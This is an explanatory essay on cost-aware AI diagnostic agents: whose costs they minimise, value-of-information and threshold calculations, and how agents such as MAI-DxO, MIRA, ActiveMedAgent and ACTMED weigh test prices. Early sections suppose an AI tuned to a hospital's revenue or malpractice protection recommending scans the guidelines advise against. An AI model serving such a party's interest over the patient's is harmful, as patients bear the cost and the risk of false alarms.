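# Whose Costs Should an AI Diagnostic Agent Minimize When It Orders Tests?

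## What a cost-aware diagnostic agent is and who bears the costs of a test

A diagnostic agent is an AI system that gathers information about a patient in steps, deciding which questions to ask, which tests to order, and when to stop and commit to a diagnosis. Most such agents now run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A cost-aware agent also weighs what a test might reveal against its cost, and several research groups have built such agents in the past two years. The cost of a test depends on whose cost is counted. The same scan can cost a patient a few hundred dollars, cost an insurer more, and earn a hospital a profit, so an agent that keeps costs low does so for a particular party.

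In *Healthcare's Alignment Problem* (2026), Robert Wachter, chair of the Department of Medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), gives the example of a 45-year-old man who has had back pain for a week. The man has no fever, no focal neurological symptoms and no history of cancer or injury, and painkillers and rest have not helped. Virtually every guideline advises against an MRI at this point. Wachter writes that an AI tuned to protect the doctor and the hospital from a malpractice suit might recommend one anyway. So might an AI tuned to the hospital's income, if the hospital works under fee-for-service, meaning it is paid for each test or treatment it performs.

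The guidelines are clear on this. *ACR Appropriateness Criteria® Low Back Pain* (2021), from the American College of Radiology, the professional body of the doctors who read the scans, describes uncomplicated acute low back pain as a benign condition that goes away by itself and warrants no imaging. Under its criteria, doctors should consider a scan if up to six weeks of treatment and physical therapy bring little or no improvement, or if a "red flag" points to cancer, a fracture, an infection or pressure on the nerves at the base of the spine. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) publishes a longer list of red flags from Choosing Wisely, a campaign against unnecessary care. That list includes numbness, bladder trouble, steroid use and osteoporosis. Wachter's description of the man mentions nothing on the list.

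An unneeded scan can also do harm by raising a false alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 in every 1,000 men like this one have a serious condition, and that the MRI correctly flags 90% of those who have it (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). It would flag 9 of the 10 sick men and 99 of the 990 healthy ones, so a man with an abnormal scan would be eleven times as likely to be healthy as sick. MedStar Family Choice DC (2024), a Medicaid insurer in Washington, warns that irrelevant findings of this sort can lead to more costly studies, unneeded treatment and unwarranted surgery.

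Giving the man his MRI would be overtesting, which means ordering tests whose expected benefit to the patient is less than their harms and costs. Undertesting means failing to order tests whose expected benefit to the patient exceeds their harms and costs. If the same man had lost control of his bladder, sending him home without a scan would be undertesting. Both definitions include costs but don't specify whose costs count.

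### The loop

*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the agent's work as an explicit procedure, using the records of 9,302 emergency visits for chest pain. The agent starts with what a doctor would know when the patient arrives: age, sex, main complaint, urgency rating, pain score, means of arrival and the history of the current illness. At each step it writes an interpretation of the evidence it has, which costs nothing. Then it either submits a diagnosis or requests one more piece of evidence, such as an examination, an ECG, a blood test or a scan. If it requests evidence, the software charges for it and adds the patient's recorded result and the running bill to what the agent sees next. The loop ends when the agent submits its diagnosis, which it must do by the twentieth step.

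Between results, the agent revises its list of likely diagnoses. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, the best-known cost-aware agent, does this explicitly. It has a single language model play a panel of five doctors (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*). "Dr. Hypothesis" keeps the three most likely conditions, with a probability for each, and updates them after every finding. "Dr. Test-Chooser" picks up to three tests that best separate the leading candidates. "Dr. Stewardship" argues for cheaper equivalents and vetoes expensive tests that will probably reveal little. The panel commits to a diagnosis once its certainty passes a threshold. Other agents follow the same routine with a few lines of instruction. *CDPR* (2026) prompts the model to keep a short list of diagnoses, choose the one examination that best distinguishes them, and stop when it has enough evidence.

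"Suffices" is where cost comes in. Wu and colleagues leave it entirely to the agent whether another test is worth its price, and agents differ a great deal on this. Ten models, working from the same instructions and the same price list, took a median of anywhere from four to eight steps and ran up median bills from $105 to $425 per patient. (The model with the $105 bill also had the best diagnostic score, so the extra spending was not obviously buying anything.)

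A test can also impose burdens other than its price. *SCOPE-AD* (2026), which describes an agent for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, notes that candidate tests can differ substantially in price, invasiveness and burden on the patient. The agent in *GraphDx* (2026) receives simple notes on each test's cost and invasiveness, and is told to treat the suggestions based on them as hints.

### Giving advice and placing orders

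Some AI tools advise a doctor, who decides whether to order the test. Wachter uses one, OpenEvidence, on his phone several times a day when he is on clinical service. It often recommends tests, but it doesn't prepare orders for him because it isn't part of his hospital's electronic health record. He expects the aims of such tools to matter more once they are built into the record and their recommendations become the default.

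This is already happening in part. Oracle (2026) announced a tool that listens to the appointment and drafts orders for laboratory tests and imaging, which the doctor reviews and approves. The tool captures what the doctor has decided and does not make the diagnosis. It completes the order using the doctor's past favorites and the organization's ordering preferences, which can be partly financial. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *What Epic is signaling for 2026*, the record-software company Epic planned a charting tool that prepares orders with suggestions based on information including laboratory results, guidelines and prior authorization requirements. Prior authorization is an insurer's requirement that it approve a test or treatment before it will pay. Such a tool can let the insurer's rules shape the draft before the doctor sees it.

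An agent can also place the order itself. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, built one called MIRA and ran it on more than 500 past emergency cases inside a simulated health record. MIRA questioned a simulated patient, ordered and read the tests, made the diagnosis and planned the treatment, choosing from more than 85,000 options. On the 311 cases that doctors also worked through, it diagnosed 87.8% correctly, compared with 78.1% for board-certified physicians. A middle course lets the agent finish only the cases it handles consistently. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, the agent kept the roughly half of cases that met a consistency threshold and diagnosed 98.9% of them correctly. Doctors are meant to take the rest.

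AI has begun to make prescribing decisions for real patients on its own. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* lets a company's AI handle routine prescription renewals. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* on a later pilot in which Nolla Health's AI writes first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review.

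Whether an agent advises or orders tests affects whose costs count. When it only advises, a doctor with a license and a conscience decides which tests to order. When it places the orders itself, its objective (the quantity its makers built, trained or instructed it to maximize or minimize) directly determines which tests the patient gets.

### One scan, four prices

Suppose a hospital's list price for a back MRI, before any insurer's discount, is $2,400. The patient's insurer has negotiated a price of $900. The patient's out-of-pocket cost is $300 of that, and the insurer pays the other $600. Because the hospital already owns the scanner and employs the staff, the marginal cost of performing one more scan is perhaps $120.

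Under fee-for-service, the hospital gains $780 from the scan. Under a fixed payment, the hospital receives one sum per patient or per hospital stay, however many tests it does. It therefore gets no extra revenue from the same scan and loses $120, even though the man's back is no different.

### The parties

The patient stands to gain a correct diagnosis and an earlier start on the right treatment, and pays in money, time, discomfort and the risk of a false alarm. One might add peace of mind to the gains, but the American College of Physicians' *Diagnostic Imaging for Low Back Pain* (2011) gives little support for that: in AAFP's summary, testing for reassurance does not reduce patients' anxiety. (The College now lists this advice as inactive, as it does all its guidance after five years.)

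The insurer, or a public payer such as Medicare, pays its share of the price now and saves money later if the test prevents a more expensive illness. The test brings the hospital revenue or uses up its budget, depending on how the payer pays. The doctor gets information and some protection against a lawsuit, but spends time following up on the result and, under some contracts, loses income.

The agent's developer gains when hospitals or insurers buy the product and keep using it, and loses when the tests it recommends cost those customers money or lead to lawsuits. Pfeffer, Hoff and Shah (2024) argue in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* that current ways of evaluating, regulating and paying for medical AI encourage uses that will probably raise the total cost of care. Society benefits from better health, pays through taxes and premiums, and loses the other uses of that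 money and scanner time.

A saving for one party often doesn't reach the others. Suhas Gondi, chief medical officer at Health Strategy, told Axios' *Future of Health Care* that when AI makes an organization more efficient, the result is generally more profit, and that without a competitive market the organization has no reason to lower its prices. An agent that cut the hospital's marginal cost from $120 to $80 could leave the man's $300 cost unchanged. AEI's *AI's Uncertain Cost Effects in Health Care* expects payers to use AI to stop payments for unneeded services while hospitals and physician practices use it to raise revenue, and calls the net effect uncertain.

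### The principal-agent problem

In what economists call a principal-agent problem, one person (the agent) makes a decision on behalf of another (the principal) but does not fully share the other's goals. "Agent" here means anyone who decides for somebody else, such as a lawyer, a broker or a doctor, and not only an AI. A patient lacks the doctor's expertise and usually can't tell whether a scan was necessary, so the patient has trouble noticing when the doctor's reasons include a fear of lawsuits.

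This is worse in medicine because a doctor has several principals at once. The doctor acts for the patient, draws a salary from the hospital and spends the insurer's money. Wachter argues that third-party payment has pushed the interests of all four further apart. He attributes most of the $6 trillion the United States spends on health care each year to physicians' decisions about what to test, what to prescribe and whom to keep in the hospital.

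If an AI makes or steers those decisions, it takes over the doctor's place in the problem. Wachter's worry is that the AI will quietly encode one set of values and spread it at scale. A doctor who orders too many MRIs affects that doctor's own patients, and a colleague down the hall may practice differently. A setting in a widely used model reaches every hospital that runs it. Owens and Bettelheim (2026), in *Medical AI's cost-benefit dilemma*, conclude that whoever designs the decision process and defines the interests at stake will hold enormous power. (They also report Wachter's remedy, which is for tools to show clinicians several options with the tradeoffs of each.)

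For the man with back pain, a developer could more or less avoid choosing whose costs to minimize by building the agent to give the medically correct answer, since the scan is bad for his health as well as for the budget. But Wachter holds that most clinical decisions have several defensible options, and that choosing between the best one for the individual and the most cost-effective one is a choice of values. He thinks an AI that optimizes care for every individual by default will put the health system on a path to bankruptcy, and one that favors cost-effectiveness will bring talk of "AI death panels" within a week.

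### Stating the question

To compare a test's benefit with its cost, an agent's objective has to combine the two. In the simplest form it looks like this:

value of a test = benefit − λ × cost

The weight λ (lambda) converts money into units of benefit, which health economists usually measure in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is one year of life in full health, or two years at half of full health. If λ is 0.00001 QALYs per dollar, the agent treats $100,000 as equal to one QALY. This amount of money per unit of health or accuracy is called the exchange rate.

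Each part of the formula must be calculated from a perspective, which is the choice of whose costs and benefits count. The MRI costs the patient $300 and the insurer $600, while a hospital under fee-for-service gains $780, which counts as a negative cost. Existing test environments already reflect such choices. Wu and colleagues price tests at Medicare's national average rates, and Nori and colleagues use prices that one large American health system published, but neither figure is what the patient pays.

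The benefit term is just as open to interpretation, and could mean the patient's health or the hospital's safety from lawsuits. Both of those test environments measure benefit by the accuracy of the final diagnosis. Accuracy is easier to score than health, but a correct diagnosis that changes no treatment does little for the patient.

The exchange rate is the easiest part to overlook. Wachter imagines an Alzheimer's drug that slows the disease by several months for $250,000 a year. An AI tuned to recommend anything that might help the individual will recommend the drug every time, which amounts to setting the exchange rate, λ, at zero. A score can also contain an exchange rate. Ferber and colleagues compared MIRA's orders with those in the hospital's records using a measure that penalizes overuse twice as heavily as underuse. On that measure, an agent that matches four recorded tests and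 adds two others has a distance of 0.50 from the record, while one that matches four and omits two has a distance of 0.33. An insurer might find that weighting about right, but a patient would not if the missing test would have found a clot in the lung.

To decide whose costs an agent should minimize when it orders tests, we have to decide whose benefit it counts, whose bill it counts, and who sets the rate at which it trades one against the other.

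## When a test is worth ordering: the value-of-information calculation

In decision theory, the standard measure of a test's benefit is its value of information, which is the expected gain from making a decision with the test result instead of without it. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) traces half of the formula to Charles Peirce, who used it in 1884 to calculate the average profit from predicting tornadoes. In 1968, Gorry and Barnett applied the approach to the sequence of tests in medical diagnosis, according to *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (2013).

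The calculation works out how each possible result would change the probability of disease, finds the best action after each result, and compares the average outcome with that of acting without the test.

### What a result does to the probability

The starting point is the prior probability p, the chance that the patient has the disease before the test. Bayes' rule gives the chance after a positive result:

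probability after a positive = (p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

The numerator is the share of patients who are sick and test positive. The denominator adds the share who are healthy and test positive. For a negative result, the numerator becomes p × (1 − sensitivity), and the denominator adds (1 − p) × specificity.

The back-pain example in the first section was this calculation done with counts of people. Of the 108 men with abnormal scans, 9 (8.3%) were sick.

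How much a test result changes the probability of disease depends on the patient's prior probability. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter published by the National Academies, gives the example of the exercise electrocardiogram, which is abnormal in about 70% of people with coronary artery disease and 15% of people without it. In a patient with a 30% prior probability, an abnormal result raises the probability to 67%. In a patient with typical angina, whose prior probability is 90%, an abnormal result raises it only to 98%, and a normal result lowers it only to 76%.

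The inputs to Bayes' rule are often unreliable. The same chapter lists 13 studies of how well CT scans detect the spread of lung cancer within the chest, with sensitivities ranging from 29% to 95%. Early studies of a test often compare very sick patients with healthy volunteers, which makes the test look better than it will be in a clinic. An agent that takes its numbers from such a study can get the wrong answer even if its arithmetic is correct.

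### The best action after each result

Suppose, with invented numbers, that treating a sick patient is worth $50,000 in health (the benefit, B) and that treating a healthy one does $5,000 of harm (H). The average gain from treating is then p × B − (1 − p) × H. This is zero when

p = H / (H + B) = 5,000 / 55,000 = 9.1%

Treating without a test is better than doing nothing when the probability of disease is above 9.1%. The threshold is low because the benefit of treating a sick person is ten times the harm of treating a healthy one, so treating one sick person justifies treating as many as ten healthy people.

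If 1,000 patients each have a 5% chance of disease and no test is available, the best action is to treat nobody. With a test that has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the doctor treats those who test positive. On average, these are 45 of the 50 sick patients, for a gain of $2,250,000, and 95 of the 950 healthy ones, for a loss of $475,000. The net gain is $1,775,000, so the test is worth $1,775 per patient before subtracting its cost.

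For any patient below the treatment threshold, the value is

p × sensitivity × B − (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × H

Above the threshold, the doctor would have treated everyone anyway. The test now helps by sparing healthy people the treatment, and does damage when it misses a sick one:

(1 − p) × specificity × H − p × (1 − sensitivity) × B

If either formula gives a negative number, the true value is zero, because the doctor can ignore the result.

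| Prior probability | Best action without the test | Probability after a positive | Probability after a negative | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Don't treat | 8.3% | 0.1% | $0 |
| 2% | Don't treat | 15.5% | 0.2% | $410 |
| 5% | Don't treat | 32.1% | 0.6% | $1,775 |
| 20% | Treat | 69.2% | 2.7% | $2,600 |
| 60% | Treat | 93.1% | 14.3% | $0 |

### Tests that cannot change the decision

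If the probability of disease is 1% before the test, a positive result raises it to only 8.3%, below the 9.1% treatment threshold. Leaving the patient untreated is the right decision whatever the result, so the test has no decision value. The formula gives −$45 here, which is the average loss if the doctor orders the test and treats patients who test positive anyway.

The test also can't change the decision when the probability of disease is high enough. A patient who starts at 60% and tests negative still has a 14.3% chance of disease, so the doctor should still treat. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013; first presented in 1991) gives the general rule that information has zero value if the probability stays on the same side of the treatment threshold after either result.

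*Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* gives a real example, from patients in Uganda with HIV and suspected tuberculosis whose sputum had shown no bacteria under the microscope. If a patient's prior probability of tuberculosis is high enough, it stays above the treatment threshold even after a negative result on Xpert, a rapid genetic test. The advice is therefore to start treating that patient without the test.

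Calculating the value of information can partly identify overtesting. On this account, if no result could change what anyone does, the test isn't worth even a small cost, no matter who bears it.

### Two thresholds and a price

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer turned the calculation into a rule for doctors, using two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Only between the two should the doctor order the test, and then base treatment on the result.

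To find the thresholds, set the value of the test equal to its cost C and solve for p. In the invented example, testing pays between

(C + 500) / 45,500 and (4,500 − C) / 9,500

| Cost of the test (C) | Lowest probability at which testing pays | Highest probability at which testing pays |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1.1% | 47.4% |
| $500 | 2.2% | 42.1% |
| $1,000 | 3.3% | 36.8% |
| $2,000 | 5.5% | 26.3% |
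| $3,000 | 7.7% | 15.8% |

A higher cost narrows the range from both ends. The test is worth most, about $3,636, to a patient exactly at the treatment threshold, where treating and not treating have equal expected value. If it costs more than that, it isn't worth ordering for any patient.

*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* calculates such thresholds for clinics in rural Burkina Faso, including the cost of the test in both. It then compares them with the probability that a feverish patient there has malaria, by age group and season. The rapid test is not indicated when that probability does not fall between the two thresholds.

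Pauker and Kassirer wrote about the risks and benefits of tests and treatments for a patient. Phelps and Mushlin (1988), in *Focusing Technology Assessment Using Medical Decision Theory*, extended the idea to ask whether a diagnostic technology is worth its cost. They compare each patient's expected outcome if the doctor has the new information to the expected outcome of the "fallback" action, the one the doctor would choose without it. They check whether the difference justifies the cost, then add it up over everyone eligible for the test.

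They also proposed a first screen that assumes the test is perfect, so it can be applied before anyone has measured the test's accuracy. In the invented example, a perfect test for a patient at 2% would be worth $1,000, because it would find the 2% who gain $50,000 and harm nobody. A scan that costs $1,200 therefore fails the screen for such patients. Only technologies that pass go on to clinical studies of their accuracy.

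A test's benefit depends partly on the cost of treatment and the dollar value assigned to a QALY. For colorectal cancer, Böttcher and Felder assume that treatment gains a sick patient 1.5 QALYs, that a QALY is worth $100,000, and that treatment costs $75,000. The net benefit of treating a sick patient is therefore $150,000 minus $75,000, or $75,000. If a QALY were worth $50,000 instead, the net benefit would be zero, and a test for the disease would have no value, whatever its price.

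### Choosing a sequence of tests

So far the doctor has had one test available and has acted right after it. A diagnostic agent may order many tests. The obvious shortcut is to pick the test whose value most exceeds its cost, look at the result, and repeat until no remaining test is worth its cost. Researchers call this approach myopic because it values each test as if no other would follow.

The myopic calculation can go wrong in the invented example. For the patient at 1%, the test is worth nothing. Suppose a second test is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first. If both are positive, the probability rises to 45%, far above the treatment threshold. Treating only patients who test positive twice is worth about $356 per patient before the cost of testing. If each test costs $100, the expected testing cost is only $111 per patient, because only the 10.8% who test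 positive the first time need the second test. A myopic agent would miss the net gain of about $245 per patient because it would never order the first test.

Heckerman and colleagues suggest a partial fix for cases where no single test is worth its cost. The program ranks the tests by net value, then calculates the value of the top two together, the top three together, and so on. If any of these groups is worth its combined cost, the program orders the first test in the ranking.

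The order of the tests also affects the total cost. Böttcher and Felder compare a $19 stool test for blood with a $649 stool DNA test, where only patients positive on both get treatment. Either order gives the same information. By their accuracy figures, for people with a 2% chance of colorectal cancer, testing costs an average of about $51 per person if the cheap test comes first and about $651 if the expensive one does.

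A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, models the whole sequence of decisions. Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, uses patient care as his main example. The model has a hidden state (what is wrong with the patient and how far it has progressed), a set of actions (wait, test or treat), and the observations that follow each action. It also needs probabilities for how the disease develops and what each test will show, and a reward or cost for every step.

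Since nobody can see the hidden state, the decision rests on a belief state, which is a list of the possible conditions with a probability for each. Bayes' rule updates it after every observation. The value of a belief state then follows from the Bellman equation:

value now = the highest, over all actions, of (expected immediate reward + γ × average value of the next belief state)

Here γ discounts later rewards, and can be 1 when the process is short. The value of a belief state depends on the values of the states that may follow it, so when the number of steps is limited, we solve the last step first and work backward. For the patient at 1%, a first positive result raises the probability of disease to 8.3%, where a second test is worth about $3,292. The chance of a first positive is 10.8%, and multiplying it by $3,292 gives the $356 that the myopic calculation left out.

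Planning a sequence of tests can take too much computation. With 20 tests to choose from, there are about 1.9 million possible sequences of five, before counting the results. MIRA, the agent in the first section that places its own orders, chose from more than 85,000 options, which makes over 7 billion ordered pairs. Hauskrecht reports that finding the best plan over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. No fast general method is known for such problems. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. Even a close approximation cannot be guaranteed in general.

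Shortcuts may do less damage than this suggests. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study by Gorry in which a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease chose one test at a time without a significant loss of accuracy. The study covers only one program and one group of diseases, but it suggests that cases like the patient at 1% may not be common. Current agents also rely on shortcuts. *MedAction* (2026), for example, treats test ordering as decisions under partial observability and uses a language model's ranked list of diagnoses in place of the exact belief state.

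### Information that changes nothing

Another popular shortcut is to ignore treatment and pick the test expected to reduce uncertainty the most. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, counted in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The expected drop in entropy is the test's information gain. *Efficient Test Selection in Active Diagnosis via Entropy Approximation* (2012) selects tests this way and describes the method as an instance of value-of-information analysis.

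*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) works out when information gain and decision value agree. The paper is about algorithms that choose which computation to run next, but the mathematics also applies to tests. Information gain equals the one-step decision value if the task is to state a probability for each possibility and the score is logarithmic, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. For other tasks, ranking by information gain can pick an option worth an arbitrarily small fraction of the best one. Information gain still puts an upper limit on decision value, so an observation that carries almost no information about what matters can't be worth much.

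Suppose a patient has a 2% chance of having the treatable disease from the earlier example. Otherwise she has one of two equally likely viruses, and rest is the only treatment for either. One test tells the viruses apart perfectly but reveals nothing about the treatable disease. It yields 0.98 bits of information but is worth nothing to her, because the result wouldn't change her treatment. The test for the treatable disease yields 0.05 bits and is worth $410. An agent that maximizes information gain would order the virus test first.

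An agent that maximizes diagnostic accuracy would do the same, since the virus test raises its chance of naming the right condition from 49% to 98%. The more valuable test doesn't improve its accuracy, because a virus remains the best guess even after a positive result. Nori and colleagues partly guard against this in their test environment by counting an incomplete diagnosis as correct if the patient's care would stay largely the same.

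Guidelines for human doctors have had the same problem. In 2013 the European Society of Cardiology recommended noninvasive tests for stable coronary artery disease only when the probability of disease was between 15% and 85%. The tests are about 85% accurate, so outside that range skipping them produces fewer wrong diagnoses. Böttcher and Felder point out that this reasoning leaves out the cost and harm of testing and treats a missed case as no worse than an unneeded treatment. By the same reasoning, doctors would use the invented test only when the probability was between 10% and 90%, and the patient at 5% would go without a test worth $1,775.

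*Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) describes an agent that divides each test's expected information gain by a cost term. Tuisov warns that ranking by the ratio of value to cost is not optimal in general, and that cost should be subtracted from value when both are on the same scale. Suppose there is time for only one of two tests. The first is worth $410 and costs $10, and the second is worth $1,775 and costs $300. The first has a much better ratio, but the second leaves the patient $1,475 better off instead of $400.

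### What the simple formula leaves out

C has to cover more than the price. Böttcher and Felder add the harm of the test itself, converted into money at the same rate as any other health loss. A colonoscopy perforates the bowel in 0.04% of patients, and 7.5% of those patients die. They put the average loss at 0.0006 years of life, or about five hours, which adds $60 to a price of $1,400. (With the 15 years of remaining life that they assume, their figures actually multiply out to 0.00045 years, or $45. Not much turns on it.)

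The calculation includes radiation risk in the same way. If a scan had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a cancer that took ten QALYs from the patient, the average harm would be 0.001 QALYs, or $100 at $100,000 per QALY. These numbers are also invented, but a harm this small can decide a close case.

Incidental findings, the unrelated abnormalities that a scan shows, can also add to its cost. Suppose one scan in five turns up something that needs $500 of follow-up and proves harmless, which adds another $100 on average. For the patient at 2%, a $300 scan now costs $500 in all, and its value is $410. Some incidental findings are serious and treatable, and their expected benefit should be added to the scan's value.

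The simple formula also assumes that treatment works as well after the test as before it. Hauskrecht notes that while the doctor investigates, a disease can get worse and it can become too late for an effective treatment. For the patient at 20%, whom the doctor would otherwise treat at once, the test is worth $2,600 if the result is immediate, but $1,700 if waiting for it cuts the benefit of treatment by a tenth. Waiting can also be useful, because symptoms that fade or worsen give the doctor evidence without a scan. The guidelines for the man with back pain rely on this when they advise up to six weeks of treatment before a scan.

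Of the things the calculation leaves out, the value of knowing for its own sake is the hardest to quantify. Snowsill, in *Modelling the cost-effectiveness of diagnostic tests*, takes the strict view that a test has no clinical utility or economic value if it does not change how doctors manage the patient. *Understanding the Medical and Nonmedical Value of Diagnostic Testing* counts three kinds of value: medical value, which works through treatment; planning value, which helps patients make better decisions about their lives; and psychic value, which is how the information affects a patient's sense of self. Someone who learns that she has an incurable disease may retire early or move closer to her children. The theory can include such decisions, even though no doctor makes them, if somebody assigns a value to the information. That value can be negative, since some people would rather not know.

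Reassurance is the benefit people most often claim for a test that won't change treatment, but randomized trials give little support for it. *Reassurance After Diagnostic Testing With a Low Pretest Probability of Serious Disease* (Rolfe and Burton, 2013) pooled 14 trials covering 3,828 patients who were unlikely to have a serious disease. Testing had no detectable effect on their worry about illness, general anxiety or how long their symptoms lasted. It may have slightly reduced later visits to the doctor, though that result appeared only after the researchers excluded outlying trials. An agent that adds a large bonus for reassurance when it tests low-risk patients is probably counting a benefit most of them won't get.

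### The numbers the theory takes as given

Every result above depends on B, H and C, and people disagree about these far more than about Bayes' rule. For example, *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reports that calculated treatment thresholds for lung tuberculosis are around 2% to 3%, while most doctors say they would not treat below 20% to 50%. In a study of 28 health professionals in Rwanda, their intuitive threshold was 52.5%. The threshold calculated from their own estimates of the harms was 2.8%, or 11.9% after the researchers added cost and regret.

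One explanation is that doctors combined the numbers incorrectly. Another, which de Rooij and colleagues also discuss, is that doctors give more weight to a death they cause by treating someone needlessly than to a death they allow by not treating, a moral position many people share. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, criticize the original threshold model for not explicitly accounting for the decision-maker's values, and they add a weight for how much a person minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease.

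Such a weight can change whether the test is worth ordering. In the invented example, the test was worth $410 to a patient with a 2% probability of disease. If she minds the harm of unneeded treatment twice as much, her treatment threshold rises to 16.7%. A positive result raises her probability of disease only to 15.5%, so the test is worth nothing. The exchange rate between QALYs and money also matters. Suppose the original $50,000 benefit and $5,000 harm were both converted from QALYs at $100,000 per QALY. An agent that values a QALY at $50,000 would halve both figures and value the test at $205 instead of $410.

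The choice of C is just as open. If the test is worth the original $410, the patient should have it when C is the $300 out-of-pocket cost from the first section, but not when C is the $900 negotiated price. The calculation is correct in both cases. Value-of-information theory takes utilities and costs as given, so it can find the best test for any set of them but cannot determine whose utilities and costs to use.

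## How current diagnostic agents are told about cost

Developers build cost into a diagnostic agent in four ways. They subtract a penalty for each test from the agent's reward, divide the information a test is expected to yield by its cost, set a budget, or include an instruction about cost in the prompt. Each method involves a judgment about how much money a better diagnosis is worth, but only the penalty makes that number explicit.

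Programs that choose tests by calculation are older than language models. Gorry and Barnett's 1968 program and Pathfinder, a 1980s system for pathologists, both used probability and decision theory. Nori and colleagues attribute the limited use of these early programs to the labor of collecting expert data about which findings go with which diseases. In 2023, SM-DDPO chose tests with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Such methods need either a simulated environment or access to a model's internals, and companies that rent out their language models don't offer that access. Most of the newer agents therefore leave the language model unchanged and build cost into the rest of the system.

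### A penalty for each test

The penalty is the formula from the first section, benefit − λ × cost, used as a score for the agent to maximize. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveMedAgent*, apply it to an agent that diagnoses from text and medical images. The agent starts with the patient's complaint and history, which are free, and can buy further "channels" of evidence, such as examination findings or a scan. After each purchase, a language model ranks the possible diagnoses again. The benefit is the change in the reciprocal rank of the correct diagnosis, which is 1 if it comes first in the list, 1/2 if it comes second and 1/5 if it comes fifth:

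score of a purchase = change in reciprocal rank − λ × (cost of the channel / cost of the dearest channel)

A small neural network studies the scored purchases from past cases and learns when to buy and when to stop.

Ma and colleagues set λ at 0.5, so the most expensive test carries a penalty of 0.5. Moving the correct diagnosis from second place to first gains 0.5, so buying that test to do so only breaks even. The most expensive tests seem to be a $300 retinal scan for their eye-disease cases and a $250 dermoscopy (a magnified view of the skin) for their skin cases. That improvement in the diagnosis is therefore worth $300 for an eye patient and $250 for a skin patient, who may have cancer. This is probably an unintended result of dividing by the price of the most expensive test. If dermoscopy doubled in price, the value of the same improvement for a skin patient would also double.

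The paper lists λ = 0.5 among its training settings, next to the learning rate and the batch size, and gives no argument for it. It does report what happens at other values. With λ at zero, the agent was right in 62.5% of cases at an average cost of $788. With λ at 10, it was right in 60.9% at $298. Going from 10 to zero thus buys extra correct diagnoses at about $31,000 each. (The paper puts the saving at λ = 5 at 55%, but its own figures, $788 and $415, come to 47%.)

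Adding a cost term doesn't always reduce accuracy. On picture cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the agent was right 48.3% of the time at $721 per case, while the same language model given every channel was right 46.7% of the time at $1,125. The difference in accuracy is well within the margin of error. Across all their experiments, Ma and colleagues found 175 cases in which the model was right with selected evidence and wrong with all of it, apparently because the extra material distracted it.

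As long as an agent can save money this way, the patient and the insurer both gain, though a hospital that earns a fee for each test still loses. Once any further savings would reduce accuracy, someone has to decide how much accuracy a dollar is worth.

### Information divided by cost

ACTMED, the agent of Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, ranks tests by a ratio. The previous section explained why such a ranking can go wrong, but the way ACTMED arrives at its ratio matters too. The paper starts from a penalty, in which the agent minimizes its wrong diagnoses plus λ times the cost of its tests. It then replaces this with

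score of a test = expected information gain / log(cost)

and λ disappears. The logarithm also flattens the differences between prices. A $1,000 test costs a hundred times as much as a $10 test, but its logarithm is only three times as large.

A ratio also gives no point at which to stop, since some remaining test always has the best ratio. The stopping rule therefore has to set the exchange rate. ACTMED orders another test only if the expected shift in the probability of disease exceeds a threshold, γ, regardless of the test's price. The rule also measures confidence by the distance from a 50% probability, which in effect treats a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad. In the previous section's invented example, the treatment threshold was 9.1% rather than 50%.

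Every test had the same cost in the experiments because, as Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues explain, realistic costs would have required expert clinical input. With equal costs, the ratio ranks tests by information alone, and the only financial limit is a cap of three tests per patient. At its strictest setting, the agent averaged fewer than two tests in five of six combinations of disease and language model. This reduces testing, but the experiments don't show whose money it saves or how much.

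*GraphDx* uses a different ratio. A language model first builds a graph that links diseases to their typical findings and findings to the tests that can confirm them. The agent then scores each test:

score of a test = value of the findings it can check / (1 + cost × invasiveness)

A finding has a high value if it is relevant to the leading diagnoses and helps tell them apart. The costs in this formula are labels rather than prices. The prompt requires the language model to rate each test's typical cost from "very low" to "very high", without numbers. Each test also gets one of three labels for invasiveness, and X-rays and blood tests both get the lowest.

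Suppose cost and invasiveness are each scored from 1 to 3, to use invented numbers. Multiplying them gives a cheap but very invasive test (1 × 3) the same penalty as an expensive painless one (3 × 1). If both tests check the same findings, the agent has no reason to choose one over the other, but the patient would probably want the painless one and the insurer the cheap one.

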